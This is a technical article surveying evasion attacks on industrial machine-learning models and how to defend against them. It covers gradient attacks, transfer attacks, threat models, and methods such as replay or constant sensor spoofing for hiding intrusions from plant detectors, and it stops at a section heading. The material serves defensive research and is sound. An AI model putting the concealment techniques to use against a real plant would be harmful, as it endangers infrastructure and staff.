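# Evasion attacks on industrial machine-learning models and how to train against them

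## Evasion attacks and the industrial models they target

An evasion attack alters the input of an already trained machine-learning model to make it predict wrongly. Factories, power grids and water plants use such models to diagnose faults, detect intrusions and estimate how long a machine will last. The models take their input from sensors, meters and network logs, so someone who can change that data before it reaches the model may be able to change the prediction.

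*Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Condition-Based Maintenance Capabilities* (Habibollahi Najaf Abadi, 2021) describes an attack on a model that detects motor-bearing faults. Vibration recordings from a two-horsepower test motor were cut into windows of a tenth of a second, and twelve features were computed for each window, such as the mean, the peak value and the frequency of the strongest vibration. A random forest, a classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees, then sorted the windows into four classes: normal, or a fault in the balls, the inner ring or the outer ring. It made practically no mistakes on unaltered data. In one window from a bearing with a damaged inner ring, the feature values ranged from −0.65 to 1.46. The attack changed each of them by 0.03, and the forest misclassified the fault as a damaged outer ring.

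The model reported the wrong fault, so a maintenance crew would at least have looked at the bearing. The attack also changed only the computed features, not the raw vibration signal. Making a damaged bearing appear healthy is probably harder. In *Adversarial Attacks on Machinery Fault Diagnosis*, Chen and Yan (2021) attacked neural networks trained on bearing data from the same university laboratory. They expected few successes in turning "faulty" into "normal", and many in turning one fault into another, because normal signals look clearly different from some faulty ones.

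### Four kinds of model

Researchers have built evasion attacks against models for four industrial tasks, including fault diagnosis. The tasks differ in the model's inputs, its outputs and the consequences of an error.

| Kind of model | Input | Output | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault diagnosis | Recent sensor readings from a process or machine | "Normal" or a particular fault | Missed fault: damage, lost production, danger to staff. False alarm: a needless stop |
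| Anomaly and intrusion detection | Sensor readings, actuator states, network and relay logs | "Normal" or "attack" | Missed attack: the intruder gains time to do damage. False alarm: wasted investigation, and operators who learn to ignore warnings |
| Remaining-life prediction | A machine's sensor history | Time or operating cycles left before failure | Estimate too high: failure in service. Estimate too low: early replacement of a sound part |
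| Electricity-theft detection | A customer's smart-meter readings | "Honest" or "theft" | Missed theft: lost revenue. False alarm: an accusation against a paying customer |

A fault-diagnosis model for a whole process usually takes as input a sliding window of the most recent readings from every sensor. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues (2024) used windows of 32 time steps from 52 sensors, or 1,664 numbers per diagnosis. From these numbers, the model computes a score for the normal state and one for each fault, then picks the state with the highest score.

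Intrusion detectors come in two main designs. A supervised classifier learns from labelled examples of both normal operation and attacks. Anthi, Williams and colleagues (2020) studied this design in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Cybersecurity Defences in Industrial Control Systems* and warned that an attacker who evades such a detector could cause damage to infrastructure, financial loss and even loss of life. An anomaly detector learns only what normal operation looks like. In *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019) attacked a version that uses a neural network to forecast each sensor's next reading. The detector subtracts the forecast from the actual reading and raises an alarm when the difference, called the residual, grows too large. To stay hidden, an attacker must keep the residual small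 on every sensor the detector monitors, including those the attacker does not control.

Remaining-life models output a quantity rather than a class, so an attack's success depends on how far it shifts the estimate. Mode and Hoque (2020), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)*, tested three types of neural network on NASA's turbofan-engine data and found that small changes to the input could seriously distort the estimates of all three. In energy-theft detection, unusually, the likely attacker is the customer, who gains directly from a wrong answer. *SearchFromFree* (2020) and *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning-based Energy Theft Detection in AMI* (2020) both study attacks on such detectors. AMI, or advanced metering infrastructure, is the network that links smart meters to the utility.

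### Evasion and poisoning

An evasion attack alters the input to a trained model without changing the model itself. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the training data so that the model makes errors even on unaltered input. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, show how poisoning can work in a water plant. In two of their three tests, they added recordings of attacks to the archive of supposedly normal operation, making up 1% to 10% of it, and eleven detectors learned to accept part of the malicious behaviour as normal. They kept the test data clean throughout. A plant can guard against poisoning by checking where its training records came from, but this does not protect it against readings altered after training.

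An adversarial example is an input altered to cause a wrong prediction. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 survey by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, adds that the input should still resemble a valid one to a human. This condition works for photographs but works poorly for a vibration trace or a table of pressures. Zizzo and colleagues point out that human perception matters less for such data, and that the meaning of a single value depends on the state of the whole plant. Industrial studies therefore need a numerical limit on how much the input is changed.

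### Measuring the size of a change

Write x for the original input, x′ for the altered one and δ = x′ − x for the perturbation, the list of changes to the individual values. A norm condenses that list into one number. The two most common in this field are:

- the ℓ∞ norm, the largest single change: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|
- the ℓ2 norm, the ordinary straight-line distance: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

The perturbation budget ε limits the size of the perturbation δ, normally by requiring ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. An attack can then shift every value at once, each by up to ε. Most studies first standardise the data by subtracting each sensor's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so ε is measured in standard deviations. If a thermometer's readings have a standard deviation of 2 °C, a budget of 0.1 permits a shift of up to 0.2 °C.

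The two norms can give very different impressions of the same attack, so a robustness figure means little unless the reader knows how the attack was limited. Shifting all 1,664 numbers in the window described above by 0.1 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1 and an ℓ2 norm of about 4.1. Some industrial studies use other measures. Chen and Yan compare the energy of the vibration signal with the energy of the added noise, where energy is the sum of the squared values, or the square of the ℓ2 norm. Zizzo and colleagues limit how many sensors the attacker controls, a version of the ℓ0 norm, which counts the changed values regardless of how much each one changes.

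### How an attack finds the right direction

Suppose an alarm sounds when 2T − P + F exceeds 0.7, where T, P and F are standardised readings of temperature, pressure and flow. With T = 0.4, P = −0.1 and F = 0.2, the score is 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.1, and the alarm sounds. An attacker with a budget of 0.15 per reading lowers the temperature reading to 0.25, raises the pressure reading to 0.05 and lowers the flow reading to 0.05. Each change lowers the score, for a total drop of 0.15 × (2 + 1 + 1) = 0.6. The score is now 0.5, so the alarm does not sound.

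The direction of the shifts matters more than their size. Three readings can each move up or down, and at this budget only one of the eight combinations prevents the alarm. Random sensor noise would seldom produce that combination, but an attacker who knows the formula can find it immediately. The attacker's advantage grows with the number of inputs. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that if a linear score has n inputs with weights of average size m, the worst-case change is ε × m × n. Many shifts that are each too small to notice can therefore change the score by a large amount. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to share this weakness.

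To attack a neural network, the attacker uses the loss and its gradient to find the right direction, because it can't be read off a formula with three weights. The loss measures how badly the model's output fits the correct label. Classifiers commonly use cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. It is about 0.11 if that probability is 90% and 2.3 if it is 10%. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's parameters, whereas an attacker raises it by adjusting only the input. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives, for each input value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. The sign of each rate gives the direction in which to push that reading.

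The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step of full size:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here L is the loss, y the correct label and ∇ₓ the gradient with respect to the input. The sign function keeps only whether each gradient value is positive or negative, so every input value with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly ε, as in the alarm example and the bearing case. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, such as "normal", so they replace y with that label and subtract the step, which lowers the loss for the wrong label. An untargeted attack accepts any error.

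For a linear score one step is the best possible attack, because the gradient is the same everywhere. In a neural network the gradient changes as the input moves, and a direction that was right at the start can be wrong halfway. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which became a standard attack through *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), therefore takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

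x₀ = x

xₜ₊₁ = Clip_ε( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

The operation Clip_ε keeps each value within ε of its original reading. PGD takes more computation than FGSM and usually finds errors that FGSM misses. Not all versions of PGD use the same limit. Pozdnyakov and colleagues clip the total shift to ε, as above, whereas Chen and Yan's formula only keeps the signal within its scaled range of 0 to 1.

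### What the attacker knows

Both formulas require the model's gradient. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the complete model, including its architecture and parameters, and can compute the gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker has only partial knowledge or access to the model's outputs alone. Some authors use "grey-box" for cases in between, but usage varies. Anthi and colleagues use it for an attacker who has the full training data and its features but does not know the target model.

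An attacker can evade a model without access to its parameters. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) describes an attacker who collects data similar to the training data and trains a surrogate model to imitate the target. If the target answers queries, the attacker can use its answers as training labels. The attacker then uses the surrogate's gradients to craft examples and sends them to the real model. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), 800 queries were enough to train surrogates whose examples misled models hosted by Amazon and Google in 96% and 89% of attempts, respectively.

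The method relies on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made on one model to fool another. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) observed transfer between image classifiers with different designs and between networks trained on separate halves of the data. The effect varied widely between pairs of digit classifiers, with examples made on one model producing error rates from 2% to 87% on the other.

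Transfer matters especially for decision trees and random forests, which are common in industrial intrusion detection. Their output changes in steps, so they have no useful gradient and FGSM cannot run on them directly. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of the field, notes that an attacker can use a differentiable surrogate instead. In Habibollahi Najaf Abadi's bearing experiment, the attacker knew the twelve features and had similar data but did not know the plant's algorithm, and made the examples on a small neural network. The evidence on single trees is mixed. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that neural networks and logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, could serve as surrogates for every technique it studied except decision trees, but a decision tree in the bearing experiment made errors on the transferred examples. For fault diagnosis in a chemical process,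 Pozdnyakov and colleagues found a surrogate attack about as harmful as white-box ones.

### From malware to industrial plants

Research on evasion grew out of spam filtering and malware detection, where spammers and malware writers altered their messages and files to avoid detection. Earlier methods worked only for linear and other simple classifiers. Biggio and colleagues extended them to neural networks and support vector machines with curved boundaries, using gradient descent to lower the classifier's score while keeping the altered sample within a maximum distance of the original. They tested the attack on malicious PDF files. They also added a term that draws the altered sample towards regions where legitimate samples are common, since a model's score is unreliable far from its training data.

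Szegedy and colleagues studied the problem in image recognition in the same year and coined the term "adversarial examples". They searched for the perturbation with the smallest ℓ2 norm that would produce a chosen wrong label. On handwritten digits, perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. In 2014, FGSM reduced the computation enough to generate such examples in quantity, including for adversarial training, which teaches a model the correct labels of altered inputs.

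Industrial studies appeared a few years later. *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) and *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (2019) are two early ones, both about detectors. In late 2019 Zizzo and colleagues hid real attacks on a water-treatment system from a forecasting detector by falsifying, on average, fewer than three of the system's twelve continuous sensors. They gave their attacker full knowledge of the detector and a model of the plant's physics, which few intruders would have. Anthi and colleagues described their 2020 work as the first to study both attacks on supervised models in industrial control systems and a defence against them. They used the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes only the few input values that most influence the output. Work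 on engines, electricity meters and bearings came out in 2020 and 2021. By 2024 Pozdnyakov and colleagues could compare six attacks and five existing defences on one process. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) evaluates detectors on a real plant as well as a simulator.

### The main test data

Few operators publish recordings of attacks on their own plants, and much of the evidence comes from three sources.

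The Tennessee Eastman process is a simulated chemical plant. *Twin Transformer using Gated Dynamic Learnable Attention mechanism for Fault Detection* (2024) describes five main units, including a reactor and a separator, and 52 recorded variables. The faults include the loss of a feed stream and a slow drift in the reaction. Studies often leave out three of the faults because these three cause no observable change in the mean or variance of the data, as *Deep Compression of Neural Networks for Fault Detection* (2021) explains.

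SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) is a working water-treatment testbed with recordings of normal operation and of staged attacks. Many researchers have used it, including Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025) in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*. After cleaning the data, Ozbek and colleagues had about 450,000 records, 12% of them from attacks.

The power-system data come from a scaled-down grid that Mississippi State University and Oak Ridge National Laboratory built with two generators and four circuit breakers. Each record has 128 features. Anthi and colleagues used the data, as did *Development of an Edge Resilient ML Ensemble to Tolerate ICS Adversarial Attacks* (2024). Attacks make up 55,663 of the 78,377 records, so a detector that labeled every record an attack would be 71% accurate.

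## What an attacker in a plant can change

A threat model describes the attacker that a defence has to stop. For an industrial machine-learning model, it must specify the attacker's aim, which signals the attacker can reach, what the attacker knows about the model, and the limits that physics, data formats and timing impose. Without these details, nobody can tell whether a robustness figure applies to an attacker the plant might face.

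An attacker's aim determines which model errors are useful. Someone who wants to hide a fault or an intrusion needs the output to stay "normal" for as long as the damage takes. Someone who wants to cause false alarms needs normal operation to be flagged as a problem, but only often enough to wear out the people who investigate the alarms. Someone who wants to misdirect maintenance needs a wrong fault label, as in the bearing experiment.

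Which signals an attacker can change depends on where they enter the system. Sensors usually send their readings to programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that run the control loop and operate pumps and valves. The PLCs pass the readings to the supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which supplies the detector's input. Many field devices are decades old and support neither authentication nor encryption, as Erba, Taormina and colleagues point out in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*.

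Erba and Tippenhauer (2020), in *No Need to Know Physics*, distinguish two points where an attacker can falsify a sensor reading. If the attacker changes the reading before it reaches the PLC, the controller acts on the false value and the process changes. If the attacker instead changes it between the PLC and the SCADA system, the controller keeps working with true values and only the monitoring data is false. The second point is much more convenient for the attacker, who can damage the process by another route and use the false readings to hide the damage.

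Researchers disagree about whether to assume that an attacker can falsify the detector's data separately from the PLC's. Zizzo and colleagues assume that the attacker can. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) argues that an attacker more realistically controls only the remote part of the network, so the PLC and the detector receive the same false values. This assumption can determine whether an attack succeeds. Zizzo and colleagues cite an earlier study that found no effective attack without separate control, even though the attacker had complete knowledge of the detector and perfect knowledge of the plant's future states.

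The black-box attacks on commercial image services relied on hundreds of queries, but an intruder in a plant who tests inputs on a live intrusion detector risks setting off the alarm. Erba, Taormina and colleagues therefore assume a black-box attacker who makes no queries but can record traffic and knows roughly what type of detector the plant uses.

### Why an ε-ball fits badly

In image research, an attacker can usually choose any input within a small distance ε of the original, so that a person cannot see the change. This region is called an ε-ball. For a vector of sensor readings, the same rule gives the attacker too much freedom in some respects and too little in others.

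It is too generous because it lets every value move at once. To use the whole ball around the 1,664-number window described earlier, an attacker would have to control all 52 sensors. Many points in the ball are also states that the process cannot produce. Erba and Tippenhauer explain this with the standard equations for a linear system, written here with s for the plant's state, u for the control commands, r for the readings and k for the time step:

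sₖ₊₁ = A·sₖ + B·uₖ

rₖ = C·sₖ + D·uₖ

A, B, C and D are matrices that describe the plant. The lower equation links the sensors to one another at any moment, a property the paper calls spatial consistency. The upper equation links each moment to the next, which gives temporal consistency. Readings also have statistical properties, such as each sensor's mean and spread. An FGSM perturbation preserves any of these properties only by accident.

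Data formats and timing further limit what an attacker can change. A pump's status is 0 or 1, so a shift of 0.1 produces a value that the plant never records. If a 32-step sliding window advances one step at a time, each reading appears in 32 successive windows, so an attacker cannot report a pressure of 5.1 bar in one window and 4.9 bar for the same instant in the next. An experiment that perturbs every window separately allows such contradictory readings.

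The ε-ball is too strict because someone who controls a sensor's output can report almost any value. In the earlier thermometer example, the budget allows a shift of 0.2 °C, but an intruder on the thermometer's data link could report a temperature 10 °C too low. The ε-ball also misses attacks that change no values. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) describes an attack on industrial intrusion detectors that changes when network observations arrive but not their contents.

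A more suitable description names the set R of signals within reach and the set V of records that the plant would accept. The attacker may then send any x′ that meets two conditions:

x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every signal i outside R

x′ ∈ V

V is hard to write down because a physical or format limit restrains an attacker only if some part of the system checks it. Erba and Tippenhauer tested a detector that learns rules about which readings and actuator states occur together. When they sent it actuator states that had never occurred, including non-integer values for switches, no rule matched and the detector raised no alarm. V should therefore describe what the plant's software accepts, which may include physically impossible values.

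A small ε is still useful for comparing models under identical conditions. It can also represent an attacker who fears that an operator will notice a larger change.

### Hiding an attack with a few sensors

Erba, Taormina and colleagues studied how well an intruder can hide damage when they can reach only some of the signals. Their main target was a detector built on an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input. This one learned only from readings of normal operation, so it reproduces unfamiliar readings badly. The detector raises an alarm when the mean squared difference between input and output, averaged over a short period, exceeds a threshold.

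The researchers compared three ways of falsifying the readings. A replay attack sends values recorded at the same hour on an earlier day. A white-box attack uses full knowledge of the detector to search each sensor's normal range for values that lower the error. In the black-box attack, the intruder trains a separate autoencoder on recorded normal traffic and uses it to turn abnormal readings into plausible ones.

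They tested these attacks on BATADAL, a simulated water-distribution network with 43 variables, and on recordings of 82 sensors from WADI, a physical water-distribution testbed in Singapore. The table gives the detector's recall, the share of attack records it flags. Lower recall means better concealment.

| Signals within reach and method | BATADAL | WADI |
|---|---|---|
| No concealment | 0.60 | 0.68 |
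| All signals, replay | 0 | 0.07 |
| All signals, white-box search | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| All signals, black-box autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| One PLC's signals, replay | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| One PLC's signals, white-box search | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| One PLC's signals, black-box autoencoder | 0.34 | 0.36 |

An attacker who can change every signal does at least as well with replay, the simplest method, as with the others. Replay becomes less reliable when the attacker controls only some of the sensors, because the old values have to agree with true ones from the rest. On BATADAL, with sensor sets chosen to favour the attacker, replay caused more alarms than no concealment until it covered 40 of the 43 variables. The paper concludes that replay fails when it covers less than 95% of the signals. Its results do not support that as a general rule, because replaying the signals of a single PLC still cut recall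 on BATADAL from 0.60 to 0.36.

An attacker in a plant must compute each false reading before the next one is due. WADI delivers readings every second. The black-box autoencoder took about 5 milliseconds, but the white-box search took 0.6 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.41, so the search would probably miss some deadlines. Collecting data was a smaller obstacle. Sixteen hours of recorded normal operation were enough to train an autoencoder that lowered recall to 0.24 when it could alter every signal.

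The researchers also ran the detector live on the testbed and manipulated its actuators in five ways. The detector caught four of the five manipulations when they were not concealed, and none when either of the new methods was used to conceal them. However, the researchers simulated the falsification and gave the attacker access to all the sensors, so the test confirms that the attacks are fast enough but not that an intruder could gain the necessary access.

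Zizzo and colleagues counted the sensors an attacker needs to control. Their attacker takes over whole sensors and can then report any value from them, but choosing those values is hard. If a cyber-attack makes a tank's level change quickly, reporting the old level as a constant still triggers an alarm, because it contradicts the other readings. The forecasting detector's next forecast also depends on the false readings already sent, so every adjustment changes the forecast that the attacker is trying to match.

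The earlier figure of fewer than three sensors out of twelve applied to continuous readings. When the detector also monitored discrete states such as pumps and valves, the attacker needed 3.74 of 26 signals on average. In one case a single flow sensor was enough. These numbers apply to an attacker who can take over individual sensors. A real intruder is more likely to control the signals wired to the PLC they have broken into, which may include many useless signals and lack the one the attack needs.

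One version of the attack needs no model of the plant's physics. The attacker replaces the readings from the sensors they control with the detector's own forecasts, so the residual on those sensors is zero. The attacker does not deliberately suppress alarms on the other sensors, and Zizzo and colleagues do not expect this method to hide every attack.

### Crude forgeries

An attacker may not need such careful optimisation. Erba and Tippenhauer examined four published detectors that learn normal behaviour from data, without equations for the process. Their attacker knows neither the physics nor the alarm threshold and prepares the false readings in advance. Constant spoofing reports a sensor's long-term average. Noise spoofing draws random values with the sensor's usual mean and standard deviation. Replay works as before. The table shows recall when the attacker can falsify every signal that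 the detector checks.

| What the detector checks | No spoofing | Constant | Noise | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The recent pattern of one sensor | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Learned rules linking 43 signals | 0.47 | 0.0005 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Forecast errors for one sensor | 0.28 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.005 |
| Three sensors, now and 100 steps later | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Constant readings defeated three of the four detectors, although a person watching the trend would see that something was wrong. The rule-based detector failed because frozen readings make the plant appear to be at a standstill, and without events the detector stops checking the rules they would trigger. The forecasting detector can predict a constant value near the average almost perfectly. It detected random jumps of the usual size with a recall of 0.31, but halving their standard deviation reduced recall to 0.005.

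An attacker with only partial access could evade the rule-based detector. Falsifying 4 of the detector's 43 signals, from at most three of the nine PLCs, reduced recall to 0.014 with either constant spoofing or replay. The detector was supposed to flag a sensor that contradicted the others, but it failed to do so in practice.

The fourth detector, a support vector machine, completely resisted constant readings and noise. To find out why, the researchers retrained it with less data. When it was given readings from all three sensors at only one moment, constant readings set to each sensor's median reduced recall to zero. With readings from one sensor at two moments, all the forgeries succeeded. Its resistance therefore came from checking relations between sensors and over time together. A version trained only on normal data was just as resistant, so the resistance did not depend on training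 with examples of attacks.

The support vector machine had an easier task than the other detectors because it monitored only three simulated sensors. Replaying all three defeated it, while replaying two left recall at 0.77. The researchers did not test attacks optimised against it, so its results show resistance only to crude forgeries. They also had to rebuild the rule-based and forecasting detectors from published descriptions, so the originals may perform somewhat differently.

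### Changing one variable

Fault classifiers can fail when an attacker changes a single number. Zhuo, Shardt and Ge (2022) reasoned in *One-Variable Attack on The Industrial Fault Classification System and Its Defense* that an intruder is more likely to reach one sensor than many. Their black-box attacker can see the classifier's outputs, which is more access than the attacker in the water-distribution study gets from recorded traffic.

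Researchers trained a neural network to classify samples from the Tennessee Eastman process as normal or as one of 21 faults, and attacked only the samples that it classified correctly. Changing one variable by 10% of its value made the network misclassify 36.5% of these samples, and changing it by 20% made it misclassify 62.6%. The network already misclassified 24.2% of unaltered test samples, so many of its correct answers were probably close to being wrong. Consistent with this, the faults it classified most accurately were among the hardest to attack. A support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares a sample with the most similar training samples, were somewhat harder to fool but less accurate.

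With the ℓ2 norm held equal, changing one variable succeeded about as often as FGSM and PGD on the Tennessee Eastman data, and more often on a second dataset about surface defects in steel plates. The norm partly explains why the two gradient attacks did no better, even though they can alter every variable. Under an ℓ2 limit of r, an attack that moves n variables equally can shift each by only r/√n. On a linear score whose weights have average size m, this changes the score by r × m × √n. Changing a single variable by r changes the score by r times that variable's weight. With 52 variables, changing one has the larger effect if its weight is more than about seven times the average.

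Changes to variables 17 and 48 fooled the network most easily. For samples of fault 4, changing any one of about 31 of the 50 variables considered could make the network misclassify them as fault 11. Many pairs of faults were easy to confuse in only one direction. For example, it was easy to make the network mistake fault 21 for fault 20, but not fault 20 for fault 21. A plant can use this kind of analysis to decide which sensors to protect first.

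Zhuo and colleagues also hid the altered samples from people. Engineers often inspect data with dozens of variables by reducing each sample to a point in a two- or three-dimensional plot. The reduction may use principal component analysis (PCA), which projects the data onto the directions of greatest variation, or an autoencoder. Write z = F(x) for the point's coordinates. The effect of variable j on the plot is then

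vⱼ = Σᵢ |∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ|

The sum vⱼ measures how quickly the point's coordinates change as variable j changes. If vⱼ is small, the sensor reading can change a lot while the point hardly moves. The attack therefore tries the variables with the smallest vⱼ first. In a PCA plot of the Tennessee Eastman data, the average displacement was 0.0068 with this order and 0.1095 with a random order. With an autoencoder the reduction was proportionally smaller, from 0.1725 to 0.0702.

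An altered sample can therefore sit among normal-looking points while the classifier gives the wrong answer. The researchers did not limit the size of the change in this experiment, so a chart of the individual sensor might still reveal it. Plants that rely on reduced plots should keep these charts too.

Zhuo and colleagues propose a selective form of adversarial training. During training, they calculate how strongly each variable affects the loss for each fault, shift only the more influential half in the direction that raises the loss, and add the altered samples to the training data with their correct labels. On the Tennessee Eastman data, this made the one-variable attack less successful. Accuracy on clean data was 0.63 percentage points higher than the ordinary network's and 2.27 points higher than that of a network trained with FGSM on all variables. The FGSM-trained network was more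 robust to larger changes. The method requires a model that learns in repeated steps, so it does not apply to the other two classifiers.

### Causing false alarms with valid messages

Ahsan and Liu (2026), in *Uncovering and Understanding FPR Manipulation Attack in Industrial IoT Networks*, made harmless traffic look like an attack, whereas most research on intrusion detectors is about how an attack can pass as normal traffic. FPR stands for false-positive rate, the share of normal records that a detector flags. The traffic uses MQTT, a common protocol that lets industrial devices send readings to a server, which forwards them to subscribers.

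The attacker has already taken over one device authorised to publish on the network. They know that the detector works from recorded network packets, but not its design, its training data or the features it uses. The attack works only if the server's permission rules leave the device some freedom in how it labels its messages, which the paper describes as common practice. The device then sends messages that follow the protocol and contain relevant sensor readings, but the attacker chooses their adjustable parts to confuse the model. The attack uses neither gradients nor a surrogate model.

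Between 80.19% and 100% of these crafted messages caused false alarms, depending on the detector. Ahsan and Liu estimate that even a small proportion of such alarms could delay investigation of genuine ones by up to two hours in a day. Retraining on the crafted messages corrected those errors but made the detector much worse at recognising several kinds of real attack.

The result also shows that a small budget can be misleading. In the training data, about a fifth of the normal packets used MQTT and none of the fourteen attack types did. Ordinary MQTT messages therefore lay very far from the model's decision boundary and were highly robust by the usual standard, which considers only small changes to a message. But the attacker could send any message the protocol allowed, and many of those lay on the other side of the boundary.

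### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Stuxnet, malware that sabotaged nuclear centrifuges, altered their rotation and hid the change by sending false sensor data, as Erba, Taormina and colleagues recount. An attacker with enough resources can therefore get the kind of access that most of these studies assume. However, neither Stuxnet nor the experiments above, which used simulators, recorded data and testbeds, are evidence that anyone has evaded a machine-learning model in a working plant.

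There is little evidence about how often machine-learning systems are attacked in practice, which led Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) to survey 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*. They found no characteristic of an organisation that predicted its exposure to threats. They also found that organisations put more defences in place if they had been exposed to threats or expected to become a target. A plant that has noticed no threats may therefore have prepared little.

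Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, questioned 12 professionals in machine learning or security. Five had encountered security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects. Of the eight who had worked with neural networks, five said poisoned training data best matched their idea of the danger, two chose altered inputs and one chose reverse engineering of the model. Concern about such attacks was associated with a background in security, but not with one in machine learning. The researchers recruited through a cybersecurity conference and a university's alumni network, so the answers are weak evidence about plant engineers, but they suggest that the people who build a model may not be the ones who worry about attacks on it.

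The research may be partly responsible for the gap. Jedrzejewski, Thode and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Industry*, reviewed studies of attacks and defences in industrial settings and scored each for academic rigour and practical relevance. All scored high on rigour and low on relevance. The reviewers found that the studies were carefully designed and well documented but had little connection to practitioners' work. An attack that alters every sensor reading by a tenth of a standard deviation fits that criticism, because a plant engineer cannot easily say who could carry it out.

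A successfully concealed attack raises no alarm, so a lack of reports would not prove that plants are safe. Since the likelihood of an attack is unknown, operators can more usefully start by considering how much damage a wrong model output would cause and which signals an intruder could reach.

### A threat model for an invented plant

A fictional paper mill stores cooling water in a tank with a floor area of 25 m². Fixed-speed pumps fill and drain it at 40 litres per second. A fault-diagnosis model receives 24 signals from three PLCs every ten seconds and labels each five-minute window as normal, a leak, a worn pump or a stuck valve. The mill's engineers consider an intruder who wants to hide a leak.

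| Entry | The mill's answer |
|---|---|
| Aim | Keep the model's answer at "normal" for 30 minutes while the tank leaks |
| Point of entry | The link from PLC A to the data server; the control loop still receives true readings |
| Signals within reach | 8 of 24, including the tank level, inflow and outflow |
| Signals out of reach | 16, including the water pressure at the bottom of the tank, which PLC B reports |
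| Knowledge | Two weeks of recorded readings from PLC A; no access to the model or its answers |
| Physical limits | The level must match the flows and the pressure |
| Format limits | Valve states are 0 or 1; the server rejects levels outside 0 to 4 m |
| Timing | One value per signal every ten seconds, with no later corrections |

A leak of 5 litres per second lowers the water by 12 mm a minute, or 360 mm in half an hour. The intruder reports a constant level. Because inflow and outflow are equal, this false value agrees with everything else PLC A reports, so the intruder needs to falsify only one signal.

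If the level normally varies with a standard deviation of 50 mm, the false reading is eventually 7.2 standard deviations from the truth. A test with ε = 0.1 would cover only the first 25 seconds of this attack, and it would also assume that the intruder can alter 16 signals that are actually out of reach. The pressure at the bottom of the tank falls by about 3.5 kilopascals, which contradicts the constant level reading. The model can detect the leak if it has learned how those two sensors relate. If the intruder also reaches PLC B, the contradiction disappears, and the mill needs a measurement that passes through neither controller.

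## Measuring how an unprotected model fails

Before adding a defence, plant operators need to measure how their existing model behaves under attack. This baseline shows which attacks do the most harm and how much they must alter the input, and it is needed to tell whether a defence has helped. Operators have an advantage over an intruder because they own the model and can compute its gradients and query it as often as they like.

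### The procedure

1. Keep back test recordings that played no part in training, and standardise them with the means and standard deviations of the training data.
2. Choose a range of ε that starts at 0, and convert it into bar, degrees or litres per second for the most important sensors.
3. As a control, add random noise: at each ε, shift every value by +ε or −ε with equal probability.
4. Run FGSM and then PGD at the same values of ε.
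5. Train a surrogate on the model's inputs and outputs, attack the surrogate, and give the resulting examples to the real model.
6. Plot accuracy against ε, with one curve for each attack.

The noise in step 3 has the same ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms as an FGSM perturbation that moves every value. Only the signs differ, so the gap between the two curves shows how much of the damage comes from choosing the right direction. A model that fails under noise alone has a reliability problem even if nobody attacks it.

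The curves also show whether the attacks work properly. PGD should do at least as much damage as FGSM. An attacker with the whole model should do at least as much damage as one with a surrogate, because the first attacker could build the surrogate too. If either expectation fails, the stronger attack probably has a bug or poor settings, and the model is weaker than its curve suggests.

Step size is a common cause of weak attacks. Mode and Hoque used the basic iterative method (BIM), a form of PGD that starts from the original input, with 100 steps of 0.003 and ε = 0.3. Those steps add up to exactly 0.3, so a reading reaches the limit only if its gradient keeps the same sign in all of them. Larger steps, with the total change clipped at ε, let the attack make up for steps in the wrong direction. AutoPGD, one of the attacks that *ReLATE+* (2025) describes for time-series classifiers, adjusts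 the step size as it runs.

Published attack code can also be faulty. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that unverified implementations and unequal computing budgets can make a model look safer than it is. Their benchmark, AttackBench, ranks implementations of gradient-based attacks under identical conditions. Choosing from this ranking is better than using the first implementation that runs.

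### DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and saliency maps

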